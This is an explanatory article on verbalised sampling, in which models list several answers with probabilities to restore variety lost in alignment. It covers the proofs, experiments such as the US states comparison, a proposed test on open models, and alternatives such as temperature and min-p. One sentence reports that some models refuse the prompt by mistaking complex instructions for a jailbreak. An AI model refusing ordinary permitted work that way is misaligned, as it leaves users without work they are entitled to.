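The missing 0.15 may be an arithmetic slip or belong to jokes that the model did not list. Either way, normalising shares it among the listed jokes. Dividing by the total also works when the total is above 1, so 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which add up to 3.8, become 0.24, 0.21, 0.21, 0.18 and 0.16. A total that high suggests that the model rated each joke separately, in which case the weights may mean little.

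With a ceiling of 0.10, the probabilities of five answers always add up to less than 0.5 instead of 1. If the model wrote 0.09, 0.08, 0.08, 0.07 and 0.06, normalising would give the same weights as in the previous example. Normalised weights therefore don't show whether the listed answers are common or rare, so the original numbers are worth storing too.

To combine several calls, the software can normalise the probabilities in each list and then average them across calls, counting a missing answer as zero. If California has a normalised probability of 0.30 in one call and 0.20 in a second, but is missing from a third, its combined probability is 0.17.

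Zhang and colleagues tried both kinds of draw in simulated conversations in which one person asks another to donate to charity. In one version, they prompted the model for every plausible reply, and software drew one uniformly. In the other, they prompted it for five replies, and software drew one using the probabilities the model wrote. They compared simulated and real donations with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 at worst. The uniform version came closer to the real donations for all nine models, averaging 0.20 against 0.25. The closer match therefore did not need the written probabilities, but the test does not show that uniform draws are better, because the versions also differed in the number of replies.

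### Why a request for a distribution should help

*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) points out that separate calls tend to produce similar answers because the model generates each one independently and nothing discourages similarity. When one reply contains several answers, each depends on the earlier ones, and lists in ordinary writing seldom repeat an item.

Zhang and colleagues base their explanation on the model's most likely reply to a prompt. A collapsed model's most likely reply to "Tell me a joke about coffee" is one familiar joke. If the prompt asks for five jokes with probabilities, the most likely reply is still a single text, but it contains five jokes. A list prompt, which asks for five jokes without probabilities, should benefit in the same way. The researchers argue that asking for probabilities has a further benefit, and support this with three formal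 claims.

The proofs assume full collapse, meaning that the aligned model gives the same reply to a given prompt every time.

- A prompt for a single answer always returns the base model's most probable answer.
- A prompt for a list always returns the same k different answers. With nothing to distinguish them, the user picks one uniformly, so each has a probability of 1/k.
- A prompt for a distribution always returns the same answers with the same probabilities, p₁ to pₖ. A weighted draw then produces answer i with probability pᵢ. If every pᵢ equals the base model's probability for that answer, and the list contains every possible answer, the draws reproduce the base model's distribution exactly.

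The paper also bounds the error. If every written probability is within ε of the base model's, then every answer's final probability is too.

### What the third claim assumes

The claim about distribution prompts proves only that a reply in this format could contain the right distribution. The proof sets pᵢ to the correct values and gives no reason to expect a model to write them. Only experiments can show whether models do, and Zhang and colleagues describe their own comparison, which used US states, as a proof of concept.

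The list must also be complete. A reply can name all 50 states, and the prompt in that comparison asked for every possible answer. With k at 5, the other 45 states cannot be drawn from that call. A list of stories cannot be complete. Under the base model, any particular 200-word story has a probability close to zero, so a figure of 0.15 beside it cannot be the probability of that text. The figure might describe a type of story, such as one in which a partner disappears, but the proof does not cover types.

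This also limits how useful the error bound is. For a story marked 0.15, ε has to be about 0.15 or more. For the states, an ε of 0.02 is as large as the average state's probability, so it could allow one state's share to double and another's to fall to zero.

Full collapse is also hard to reconcile with the procedure. If the model always returned the same reply, six calls for five jokes would give the same five jokes each time, and repeating the call would be pointless. In the US states comparison, the researchers averaged the written probabilities over ten trials, which would change nothing if every trial gave identical output.

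A list prompt can produce uneven proportions without any written probabilities if the lists vary between calls. Suppose ten calls each return five states, with California in all ten lists and Vermont in one. California then makes up 20 per cent of the pooled answers and Vermont 2 per cent. These proportions may not be the right ones, but they contradict the claim that list prompts give uniform distributions at best.

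The experiments also do not match the proof of the third claim, which requires a weighted draw. For poems, stories, jokes and short-answer questions, Zhang and colleagues kept every answer and counted each one equally. By the reasoning of the second claim, verbalised sampling used this way is a list prompt. If it still does better than an ordinary list prompt, asking for probabilities must change which answers the model writes, which is possible but not covered by the proofs.

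### Choosing k and the wording

A larger k usually increases variety but lowers quality. Zhang and colleagues found this trade-off when they varied k from 1 to 20 for poems by GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts that asked for one answer, two answers or all the answers at once, usually collecting 50 answers to each question. Asking for all the answers at once gave the most varied set. These prompts did not ask for probabilities, so the benefit of a long list does not depend on verbalised sampling.

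A k of 20 is therefore reasonable for short answers that are easy to check. For work that needs more care, 5 is a better starting point, and the researchers used it to generate competition mathematics questions.

The word used for the number seems to matter less. Zhang and colleagues tested seven definitions, including probability, percentage, confidence score and perplexity, and found that none was consistently best. They chose "probability" for the basic prompt and VS-CoT, and "confidence" for VS-Multi.

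The choice affects how the numbers can be used. The VS-Multi prompt defines confidence as how representative or typical a response is. Five typical jokes could all reasonably score 0.8, and dividing those scores by their total would not turn them into probabilities. Perplexity cannot be used directly as a weight either, because a lower value means a more probable answer. Asking for a probability between 0 and 1 is simplest for weighted draws.

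### Weak models and faulty output

The prompt requires the model to write the answers, estimate their probabilities and keep to the format all at once. Zhang and colleagues report that less capable models sometimes write worse answers as a result, and that larger models lose less quality. Their poem scores, which a model judge awarded, support this for only one of the two model families they compared.

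| Model | Quality, direct prompt | Quality, basic VS prompt | Quality, VS-Multi |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.1 | 56.5 | 61.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.6 | 63.7 | 69.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.4 | 51.6 | 56.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.6 | 65.0 | 74.6 |

The larger Gemini model lost much less quality than the smaller one, but the larger GPT model lost slightly more than the smaller GPT model. VS-Multi avoided the loss in all four models, so it is worth trying when the basic prompt lowers quality.

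Some models refuse the prompt. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that they can mistake complex instructions for a jailbreak, an attempt to get around a model's safety training. It says moving the instructions to the system message usually solves the problem, but gives no figures.

Replies can also break the requested format. Common faults include text before the JSON, a probability written as "15%" instead of 0.15, and four answers when the prompt asked for five. A parser can correct the first two, but it should record missing answers and failed calls, because otherwise a method that often fails could look better than it is.

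Long answers raise the risk of a cut-off reply. Twenty 500-word stories come to roughly 13,000 tokens, while the experiments allowed 8,192 per reply. A cut-off JSON reply will usually fail to parse, so even the completed stories could be lost.

A model may instead shorten each story to fit them all in. Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by including a target length in the creative-writing prompts for every method. A tester should still check the actual lengths.

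### Repeated answers

Asking for several answers does not guarantee that they will differ in substance. Zhang and colleagues asked for jokes about fairy-tale characters and printed five that verbalised sampling produced. Two were about Snow White breaking up with her prince, and a third was about Cinderella running away from the ball, which had also come up twice with direct prompting.

Separate calls are also likely to produce repeats, because no call has access to the others' answers. VS-Multi reduces this risk by keeping earlier answers in the context. Another option is to collect more answers than needed and remove near-duplicates.

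*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* describes a more formal way to choose a varied set from a pool. It scores a set by both the quality of the answers and the differences between their embeddings. For two answers with qualities κ₁ and κ₂ and a cosine similarity of s, the score is

κ₁ · κ₂ · (1 − s²)

Identical answers score zero. If quality is equal, a pair with a similarity of 0.3 scores 0.91, and a pair with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.19. One version of the method looks for the highest-scoring set regardless of how often each answer came up, so it could work on answers pooled from several verbalised-sampling calls, with a judge's ratings as the measure of quality.

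Removing repeats is sensible when the user wants ideas, but it would distort a simulated survey.

### Time, cost and a single answer

If the user needs all N answers, verbalised sampling need not use many more tokens than direct prompting. The model writes about the same amount of answer text, plus the probabilities and formatting, but processes the original request fewer times. VS-CoT adds tokens for reasoning, and VS-Multi adds them for conversation history. The table shows the difference for 30 answers when k is 5.

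| Method | Calls | Can the calls run at the same time? | Earlier answers processed again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 30 | Yes | 0 |
| One new answer per turn in a conversation | 30 | No | 435 |
| List prompt or basic VS prompt | 6 | Yes | 0 |
| VS-Multi | 6 | No | 75 |

Direct prompting can still be faster, because 30 short calls can run at once, while each verbalised-sampling call has to produce five answers one after another.

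Generating five answers to use only one takes roughly five times as many output tokens and five times as long. This may be worthwhile for a joke or a story idea if the software picks one of the five at random and shows only that one. Taking the answer with the highest probability would favour the most conventional one again. Asking the model to pick at random is also risky, because Janus found that text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97 when asked for a random number. In a chat window, the user can number the five answers and roll a die, rolling again on a six. For a factual question with one right answer, a direct prompt uses fewer tokens and is usually sufficient.

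## Checking whether the pre-trained distribution is what comes back

Saying that verbalised sampling restores the distribution a model learned in pre-training is a stronger claim than saying it makes answers more varied. The difference matters a great deal in a simulated survey, though it may not matter to a writer who wants five jokes.

### What can survive alignment

The claim that pre-trained variety survives alignment can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence: the model can still give the other answers, it can state how common they are, or it generates them at those rates. For example, a model could list all 50 US states, correctly write 12 per cent beside California, and still reply "California" nine times out of ten when asked for one state.

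| What survives | Evidence needed | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The answers | Each one appears under some prompt, or ranks above wrong answers in the model's token probabilities | A few unusual examples |
| The stated rates | Written probabilities match the base model's probabilities across the full set of answers | Numbers that look reasonable |
| The generated rates | Frequencies over many separate calls, or probabilities computed from the model, match the base model's | A higher variety score |

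Verbalised sampling with a weighted draw relies on the stated rates, not the generated ones, because software does the drawing.

### The variety recovered from Tulu 3

On the Tulu 3 poems, Zhang and colleagues found that verbalised sampling retained 66.8 per cent of the base model's semantic diversity after DPO, while direct prompting retained 23.8 per cent. Verbalised sampling thus recovered a little over half of the diversity lost under direct prompting.

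Part of this benefit was present before preference training began. At the SFT checkpoint, direct prompting scored 20.8 per cent and verbalised sampling about 30 per cent. Verbalised sampling must therefore counteract something besides bias learned from preference pairs. Even with it, the poems were about a third less varied than the base model's at every stage.

These percentages compare amounts of variety, and two equally varied distributions can be very different. Suppose a base model tells four jokes with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a prompt makes the aligned model tell them with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The effective number of jokes is 3.6 in both cases, but the base model's most common joke is now the rarest. Four new jokes could also score 3.6. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own measures, which can show that a model's output has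 narrowed but not which perspectives it has lost.

The story examples have this limitation too. Verbalised sampling produced stories about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing behind his turntables, instead of the three "Without a goodbye" stories about Elara. The new set is clearly more varied, but the comparison includes no stories from a base model, so it cannot show how often one would write about dying stars.

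The probability ceiling is another reason to distinguish variety from recovery of the base model's distribution. Lowering the ceiling generally makes creative writing more varied, but the base model's distribution doesn't change, so the outputs at different ceilings cannot all match it. A user who keeps lowering the ceiling may get answers more unusual than the base model's.

### The comparison with RedPajama

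The US states experiment comes closer to testing proportions. Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to list the states with a probability for each, and averaged the probabilities it wrote over ten trials. The KL divergence between these averages and how often each state's name occurs in RedPajama was 0.12. Direct prompting mostly repeated a few states, such as California and Texas.

This is good evidence that the model can write a broad and plausible distribution. It is harder to judge from 0.12 alone how much the model knows about the proportions. Suppose ten states each made up 4 per cent of the mentions in a corpus and the other forty made up 1.5 per cent each. A list giving every state 2 per cent would have a KL divergence of about 0.1 from that corpus, in either direction, even though it contains no information about which states are common. The 0.12 therefore needs to be compared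 with the score of an even list against the real RedPajama frequencies.

Corpus frequency is also only a proxy for the base model's probabilities. Claude's base model is not public, and RedPajama is not the text Anthropic trained it on. A count of state names includes many passages that are not about states, because "Washington" is often the capital or the president and "Georgia" may be the country. A base model's probabilities also depend on the prompt. After "Name a US state:", the model might favour the states people usually give as examples over those that appear most often in the news.

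The written probabilities could also come from general knowledge. A model that can recall that California has many more people than Wyoming could write sensible probabilities without access to the rates at which its base version would name each state. Large states tend to get more mentions, so a question about states cannot easily separate the two explanations. A question about dogs' names in stories would be more informative, because no familiar statistic gives the answer.

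Zhang and colleagues also made a comparison with RedPajama for their 40 open questions, each of which has at least 20 valid answers. There they calculated the KL divergence from how often each answer appeared. On this measure, verbalised sampling came closer to the RedPajama frequencies than the other prompting methods did, and VS-Multi came closest. The 0.12 comes from the probabilities the model wrote beside its answers, so neither result can confirm or contradict the other.

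Counting listed answers also limits how close the match can be. If every call returns 20 different answers, no answer can exceed 5 per cent of the total. An answer that makes up 20 per cent of corpus mentions would be under-represented even if the model gave it a probability of exactly 0.20 every time. Sampling answers in proportion to those probabilities would remove this limit.

### Answers that survive but rarely appear

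Banayeeanzade and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence that a model can retain answers it rarely gives. They tested 14 language models and traced the loss of variety to the probabilities of individual tokens. They aimed for an even distribution over valid answers rather than the base model's distribution, and they did not test verbalised sampling.

They distinguish two properties that a model's token probabilities should have. Order calibration means that every token that can lead to a valid answer is at least as probable as every token that cannot. Shape calibration means that each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid answers it can lead to. If "New" is a single token, for example, it begins the names of four of the 50 US states and should have a probability of 8 per cent, while "Texas" should have 2 per cent.

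For questions with a known set of answers, the researchers could compute the exact probability of every valid reply. They did this for US states with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using a range of temperatures and several rules for discarding unlikely tokens. One rule had the unrealistic advantage of being given the number of valid tokens at each step, though not which tokens they were. It kept that many from the top of the ranking, and validity and diversity both reached their maximum of 1.0.

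The model could therefore still produce all 50 states, and it ranked the tokens that lead to them above the rest, but it gave a few states most of the probability. Raising the temperature alone did not fix this, because invalid replies gained a large share of the probability before the states became evenly likely.

The results were less encouraging for sequences of random digits whose sum had to satisfy a condition. Even the rule that used the true number of valid tokens fell short of the maximum. The ranking mixed valid and invalid tokens, so the order of the tokens was wrong as well as the shape of the distribution.

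In open-ended writing, nobody can list the valid tokens in advance, so Banayeeanzade and colleagues forced the model to continue with each candidate token in turn, let it finish the text, and had another model judge the result. On 100 texts, the judge agreed with human labels about 81 per cent of the time. For a story beginning with "In", the token ranked 35,007th was "Darth", and the resulting story, about a droid, scored 10 out of 10. The token ranked 208th produced "Ineeded to write a story, so I did", which scored 7. Any cut-off based on rank that kept "Darth" would also keep the lower-scoring token.

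They also measured how much variety these buried tokens could add. Restricting the first two steps to tokens labelled valid gave an embedding diversity of 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary cut-off rule and 0.25 for sampling without a cut-off. The reported spreads are between 0.11 and 0.15, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

Small losses at each token can become large over a whole text. The researchers prove this for a simplified model in which each token's probability is a fixed fraction of the one ranked above it. If almost every output must be valid, and m steps offer a choice between valid tokens, temperature scaling can achieve a diversity of at most about

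2⁻ᵐ

Ten such steps leave about 0.1 per cent of the diversity of an even distribution. Real token probabilities do not follow this pattern exactly, so the result explains how losses build up but does not predict their size in a particular model. Larger models in the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families ranked valid tokens only slightly better than smaller ones.

These limits apply to methods that adjust or filter the next-token probabilities for a fixed prompt. Verbalised sampling changes the prompt, and each answer the model lists changes the probabilities for the next one. Once "California" is in the list, another state becomes much more likely. The results therefore do not rule out recovering answers through prompting.

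Banayeeanzade and colleagues leave open whether pre-training, instruction tuning or preference training causes the uneven probabilities. If the base model also favours a few states, restoring its distribution would not give every state an equal chance, so a user would need to decide which of the two they want.

### Distributions that models can state but not sample

A model can also describe a distribution correctly and then fail to follow it. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) put the target distribution in the prompt and asked for one draw. Their main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model. When the prompt described a coin that lands on heads with probability 0.005, the model gave "Heads" a probability of 0.678.

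They measured the error with total variation distance, which for a sampled distribution p and a target q is

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common. For the coin, it is 0.673. With a limited number of draws, even a perfect sampler's results will differ slightly from the target distribution, so the researchers subtracted the distance expected from a perfect sampler to get the excess distance.

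For five families of distribution, including biased coins and geometric distributions, the model correctly identified the family and its parameters for 90 to 100 per cent of the targets, but its median excess distance ranged from 0.37 to 0.82 across the families. For 27 targets with few outcomes, the model's exact probabilities were also computed, and their median distance was 0.37. The error was therefore already in the model's probabilities before sampling.

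They then compared several remedies on 100 targets from five other families. The last two columns of the table show accuracy on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, and IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions.

| Method | Excess distance | Reduction | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.589 | – | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Verbalised sampling, best case | 0.518 | 12% | 58.4% | 51.2% |
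| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 19% | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised training on target probabilities | 0.406 | 31% | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on the mismatch | 0.376 | 36% | 58.3% | 52.8% |

The best temperature removed less than a fifth of the error, even though it was chosen using each setting's distance from the target, which is not known in practice.

Verbalised sampling performed poorly partly because the model often failed to produce usable lists. With one list per target, only 5 to 45 per cent of replies could be parsed, depending on the prompt, and the excess distance was about 0.95. The figure in the table comes from combining ten lists per target, using a prompt that names the valid outcomes. The lists were also inaccurate, with a median distance of 0.71 from the target.

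This weakens the idea that a model's written probabilities reliably avoid its sampling errors, but only for a very small model. Arabi and colleagues point out that Zhang and colleagues used much larger models and reported greater gains in the larger ones. Four larger untrained models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, sampled no better than the smallest one when asked for single draws, but the test of verbalised sampling did not include them.

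The tasks also require different abilities. One target was the distribution of the highest number rolled on three four-sided dice. The prompt gave the formula, which yields probabilities of 1/64, 7/64, 19/64 and 37/64 for 1, 2, 3 and 4. A model can repeat the formula correctly and still make an arithmetic mistake when writing the list. Recalling roughly how often people mention California requires no such calculation. A model that fails on the dice may therefore still succeed on the states, but that success would not show that it can work out a new distribution.

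The reinforcement-learning method in the table rewards answers that the model gives too rarely. For each prompt, the model produces 64 answers. Answer i, with outcome xᵢ, then receives

Aᵢ = 2 · [q(xᵢ) − share of the other 63 answers with outcome xᵢ]

If the target is a fair coin and the model produces 46 heads and 18 tails, each head receives a score of −0.43 and each tail +0.46, so training makes tails more likely. Excluding one family with many rare outcomes, the median excess distance on the training targets fell from 0.477 to 0.101.

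Rewarding variety alone had the opposite effect. When the researchers trained another copy of the model to give valid answers with high entropy, without reference to the target, the excess distance on the same targets rose to 0.663. If a coin should almost always land on tails, the untrained model's answers are already too random, so making them more varied makes them less accurate.

The researchers also trained the model on coloured balls drawn from urns and on survey answers from different countries. They removed the stated probabilities from the test prompts, so the model had to infer the proportions from the urn's contents or the respondent's country. Training still reduced the excess distance by 56 to 69 per cent. This version is closer to recovering learned proportions, but the targets were still urn contents and survey results rather than a base model's probabilities. Training on these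 tasks also lowered the MMLU score by 2.1 points.

### Evidence from base and aligned models

Other researchers have found the same mismatch between stated and sampled distributions. According to the literature review by Arabi and colleagues, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) showed that models settled on one answer when asked to sample from a distribution, yet described that distribution correctly in a single call. The collapse worsened at each stage of post-training. The review also reports that Meister and colleagues (2025) found a mismatch for opinion distributions and that Gu and colleagues (2026) found one in frontier models.

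According to the review, West and Potts found in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) that aligned models did worse than their base versions at generating random numbers and at games in which a player needs to be unpredictable. This supports the view that alignment makes sampling worse. Zhang and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that base models have variety worth recovering.

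This is a good reason to treat the base model as a useful target, but it does not show that verbalised sampling restores the base model's distribution. More random output would not show this either, because the base model davinci slightly favoured 42 in Janus's early test. A prompt that made every number equally likely would give more random output than davinci without matching its distribution.

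### What a change of prompt can reach

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changing how people use a finished model cannot by itself repair the loss of variety. They base this on suppressing the Olmo 3 models' reasoning, and did not test verbalised sampling or any other request for several answers at once.

Verbalised sampling nearly tripled the semantic diversity of the Tulu 3 poems after DPO without changing any weights, so such a request can have a large effect.

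The pessimistic conclusion is more persuasive if it is about restoring the base model's exact proportions. No experiment described so far has shown a prompt doing this across a range of questions. Results from Arabi and colleagues also suggest that training can correct a small model's proportions better than prompting does.

The experiment on suppressed reasoning also shows the risk of measuring recovery with a single score. On school mathematics problems, suppressing the reasoning raised the contradiction-based measure from 0.70 to 0.87, but semantic diversity hardly changed and accuracy fell. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the increase to a wider range of wrong answers.

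### A test on an open model

Anyone with access to a base model and its aligned version can test, without relying on a corpus, whether prompting restores the pre-trained distribution. Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B are suitable because their developers have published both versions. The test works best on questions whose valid answers can all be listed.

1. Choose about 20 questions, including some whose answers have no obvious ranking by size or fame.
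2. Write five versions of each question that a base model can continue naturally, such as "A US state chosen at random:".
3. For every valid answer, multiply the base model's token probabilities at temperature 1. Include the token that ends the answer, so that the probability of "New York" does not include "New York City".
4. Divide each result by the total for all valid answers, then average over the five versions. This is the reference distribution. Record the total as well, because a low total means the base model often gave something other than a valid answer.
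5. Calculate the aligned model's probabilities for a direct prompt in the same way, using its normal chat template.
6. Run the verbalised-sampling prompt in at least 200 separate calls, also at temperature 1. Normalise the written probabilities in each valid list and average them over the calls, counting a missing answer as zero.
7. Run an ordinary list prompt the same number of times, with the same k, and give every listed answer equal weight.

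Weighted draws from those lists would converge to the average in step 6, so the tester doesn't need to simulate them. The tester should also score the verbalised-sampling lists with equal weights. Total variation distance is a convenient measure because, unlike KL divergence, it stays finite when an answer is missing. Comparing each distribution with the reference separates several possible effects.

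| Distribution compared with the reference | Purpose of the comparison |
|---|---|
| Base model with one wording, against the average of the other four | Shows how much the base model's own answers depend on wording |
| Aligned model, direct prompt | Measures the difference that needs correcting |
| List prompt, equal weights | Measures the benefit of asking for several answers |
| Verbalised sampling, equal weights | Shows whether asking for probabilities changes which answers appear |
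| Verbalised sampling, written probabilities | Shows whether the numbers bring the result closer |
| Every valid answer equally likely | Gives the score possible without any knowledge of the proportions |

Suppose the distance from the base model's distribution is 0.80 for direct prompting, 0.35 for verbalised sampling with its written probabilities and 0.30 for an even distribution, while different wordings of the base prompt give distributions 0.10 apart. Verbalised sampling would have restored much of the variety, but not the base model's proportions, because an even distribution would be closer to them. A distance near 0.10 for verbalised sampling would be strong evidence that it had recovered those proportions, provided the even distribution's distance remained well above 0.10.

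Results based on counts also need enough samples. With 50 equally likely answers, even a perfect sampler's results would differ from the true distribution by an average distance of about 0.27 after 100 independent draws and 0.09 after 1,000. For the list prompts, the tester should estimate the error by resampling whole calls instead of individual answers.

Stories and jokes need a different reference, because nobody can list them all. A tester could collect several hundred from the base model and several hundred through verbalised sampling, remove the incoherent ones, and mix the two sets. Readers who did not know the source of each text could sort them by plot or joke type. If verbalised sampling had recovered the base model's distribution, each plot or joke type would make up a similar share of both sets.

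## Choosing between prompts, sampling settings and changes to the model

The alternatives to verbalised sampling (VS) differ mainly in the access they need. Anyone can reword a prompt or switch to another model. Other methods require control over how the software draws tokens, a copy of the base model's weights, or the means to train a model. Methods that need more access can restore variety more thoroughly, but few studies have compared them with a good prompt on the same task.

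### Stratified prompts

Stratified prompting divides the possible answers into groups, or strata, and asks for an answer from one group at a time. In *SimpleStrat* (Wong, Orlovskiy and colleagues, 2024), the model proposes the groups. For "Name a US state", these might be the states east and west of the Mississippi. Software then picks a group at random, and the model gives an answer from that group.

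Because the software makes the random choice, a model's strong preference for one answer cannot override it. Suppose a model answers "California" 90 per cent of the time and "Texas" 10 per cent, both west of the river. If it answers "New York" 90 per cent of the time and "Florida" 10 per cent when asked for a state to the east, choosing the side at random raises the effective number of answers from 1.4 to 2.8. Another two-way division could double it again, but the model remains as repetitive as before within each group.

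Groups of different sizes should be chosen with different probabilities. If one group has 10 states and the other has 40, choosing between the groups with equal probability makes a state in the smaller group four times as likely to be picked, on average, as a state in the larger one. A simulated survey should therefore weight each group by its share of the population.

Wong and colleagues report that SimpleStrat's recall was 0.05 higher than GPT-4o's and that its KL divergence was, on average, 0.36 lower than Llama 3's. The two gains are measured against different baselines, and neither can be compared with the published results for verbalized sampling (VS). Zhang, Yu and colleagues took 10 of their 40 open questions from the *SimpleStrat* benchmark, but they compared VS only with direct, reasoning, list and multi-turn prompts.

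Stratified prompting needs at least one extra call to propose the groups, and later calls can reuse those groups. It should combine well with VS, since a user can request five answers from each group, but the benefit of doing both is unknown.

### Random strings, languages and personas

*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2026) proposes another source of randomness, a random string that the model writes and then uses to choose an answer. The user can have software supply the string instead, in case the model writes some strings more often than others. With numbered options, the model can convert the string to a number and pick the matching option, though it may make an arithmetic mistake. If the user already has a list of options, software can draw from it directly. Writing a story involves no such list, so the string may do little more than vary the prompt.

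Multilingual prompting asks the same question in several languages and translates the answers. The model may associate different examples with each language, but the user has to pay for the translation and check that it preserves the differences between the answers.

Persona prompts ask the model to answer as a particular kind of person. The survey experiments by Skobelev and colleagues show a limit of this approach. They gave four small models a demographic profile, a survey question and its answer options, then calculated how often two independent answers would match:

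collision probability = Σ pᵢ²

The collision ratio is the model's collision probability divided by the human one. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as the people it is imitating. Across three large surveys, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. Personas may produce differences between groups, but these models still understated disagreement within groups. The study did not test the same questions without personas, so it does not show how much the personas helped.

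### How far prompting closes the gap

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of asking instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters for stories: a direct prompt, a prompt to brainstorm ideas before writing, and a prompt for several different stories in one context. A model judge labelled eight features of each story, such as its location and main character, and the researchers averaged the entropy of the labels.

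Asking for several stories together increased variety, but no prompt brought it up to the base model's level. Variety increased with model size in base models but generally decreased with size in instruction-tuned models. The exception was Llama, whose variety stayed roughly constant with size when it wrote several stories together.

This study did not include VS. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that larger models gained more from VS than smaller ones, which is compatible with these results because a model that starts out with less variety has more to regain.

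### Routing between models

A user with several models can send each request to the one likely to give the best set of answers. Liu and colleagues tested this with 18 open models, asking for 50 answers to each prompt. Their measure is

diversity coverage = total quality of the different answers / (50 × maximum quality)

They trained a router, a small classifier that predicts which model will score highest. The table shows results on prompts from real conversations.

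| Choice of model | Different answers out of 50 | Average quality | Diversity coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random model for each prompt | 27.8 | 3.7 | 18.1% |
| Best single model overall | 42.6 | 3.0 | 23.8% |
| Router | 38.1 | 3.6 | 26.3% |
| Best model for each prompt, chosen with hindsight | 38.8 | 4.5 | 33.0% |

The router's answers were better but less varied than those of the best single model, so its gain came from quality. Choosing a model at random did worse than using one good model. Splitting the 50 answers between two routed models raised coverage slightly, to 26.7 per cent.

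The router was less useful on the hand-picked NoveltyBench prompts, which it had not seen in training. It scored 39.3 per cent, against 38.6 per cent for the model that had done best on the original prompts, and the difference was not statistically significant. Another version of the router reached 40.7 per cent, but the best single model for these new prompts scored 47.0 per cent. Testing a few models on a sample of one's own prompts may therefore be more worthwhile than reusing someone else's router.

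Training the router required many answers, 630,000 if each model answered each of the 700 training prompts 50 times. The highest-scoring router also uses each model's internal activations, which companies do not normally expose. A version that encodes the prompt separately does not need the activations, and it scored 25.7 per cent. A user could replace the study's list prompt with VS, but the router might then need new training data.

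### Temperature and cutoffs

A temperature of T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T before rescaling, so a high temperature makes rare tokens more likely whether or not they lead to a good answer.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to one city, 0.001 to each of nine other cities, and a total of 0.001 to 10,000 nonsensical tokens, spread evenly.

| Temperature | Favourite city | Nine other cities | Nonsense |
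|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 16.6% |
| 2 | 22.4% | 6.4% | 71.2% |

The nine other cities together never have more than about 8 per cent of the probability, whatever the temperature. As the temperature rises, the total probability of nonsensical tokens grows faster because there are so many of them, even though each remains very unlikely.

Cutoff rules remove unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p sets the cutoff relative to the most probable token, so a value of 0.1 removes every token less than a tenth as likely as that one.

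In the example at temperature 2, each of the other cities is about 3 per cent as likely as the favourite, and each nonsensical token is about 0.03 per cent as likely. A min-p of 0.01 would keep all ten cities and remove the nonsensical tokens, leaving the favourite with 78 per cent of the probability and the others with 2.5 per cent each. A min-p of 0.1 would leave only the favourite.

The cutoff works here because every city ranks above every nonsensical token. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that real models often mix good and bad tokens in the ranking, so a strict cutoff also removes some good tokens. If it removes a fifth of the good tokens at each of ten steps, only 11 per cent of the good sequences remain reachable.

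Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared the sampling cutoff rules on open-ended prompts, using the temperature and cutoff that gave each rule the most variety while keeping at least 80 per cent of the output valid. Top-k had the highest embedding diversity, at 0.33. Min-p scored 0.29, and top-p did no better than sampling without a cutoff. These differences are smaller than the spreads in the scores, so they are weak evidence for ranking the rules.

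Researchers also disagree about min-p, which its developers presented as a way to keep creative text coherent at high temperatures. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch dispute the claims made for it in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025). Banayeeanzade and colleagues cite this critique when arguing that variety should be judged together with quality. A fair test would try the same number of settings for each cutoff method and require the same minimum quality from all of them.

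A modest increase in temperature can still be worthwhile. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) kept min-p at 0.1 and raised the temperature from 1 to 1.5 for three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On 40 questions with known answers, average coverage rose from 13 to 21 per cent, while precision fell by less than one percentage point. Even at the higher temperature, most of the valid answers were still missing.

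Zhang, Yu and colleagues compared VS with direct and list prompts at six temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to write poems. VS gave the best balance of variety and quality for both models, and changing the temperature improved that balance further. They report that VS also combines with top-p and min-p. This is possible because VS changes the prompt, while sampling settings change only how each token is drawn.

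Changing sampling settings adds almost no computation per answer, but some chat services hide these settings. High temperatures may also damage the format of a VS reply.

### Using a base model and an aligned model together

People with access to both versions of a model can use the base version for variety and the aligned version for quality. In a method called BARE, a base model writes drafts and an aligned model refines them. This suits synthetic data generation, where a rough but unusual question may be worth correcting. The method requires two rounds of generation, and the aligned model may rewrite different drafts into similar answers. Measuring variety before and after refinement would show whether this has happened.

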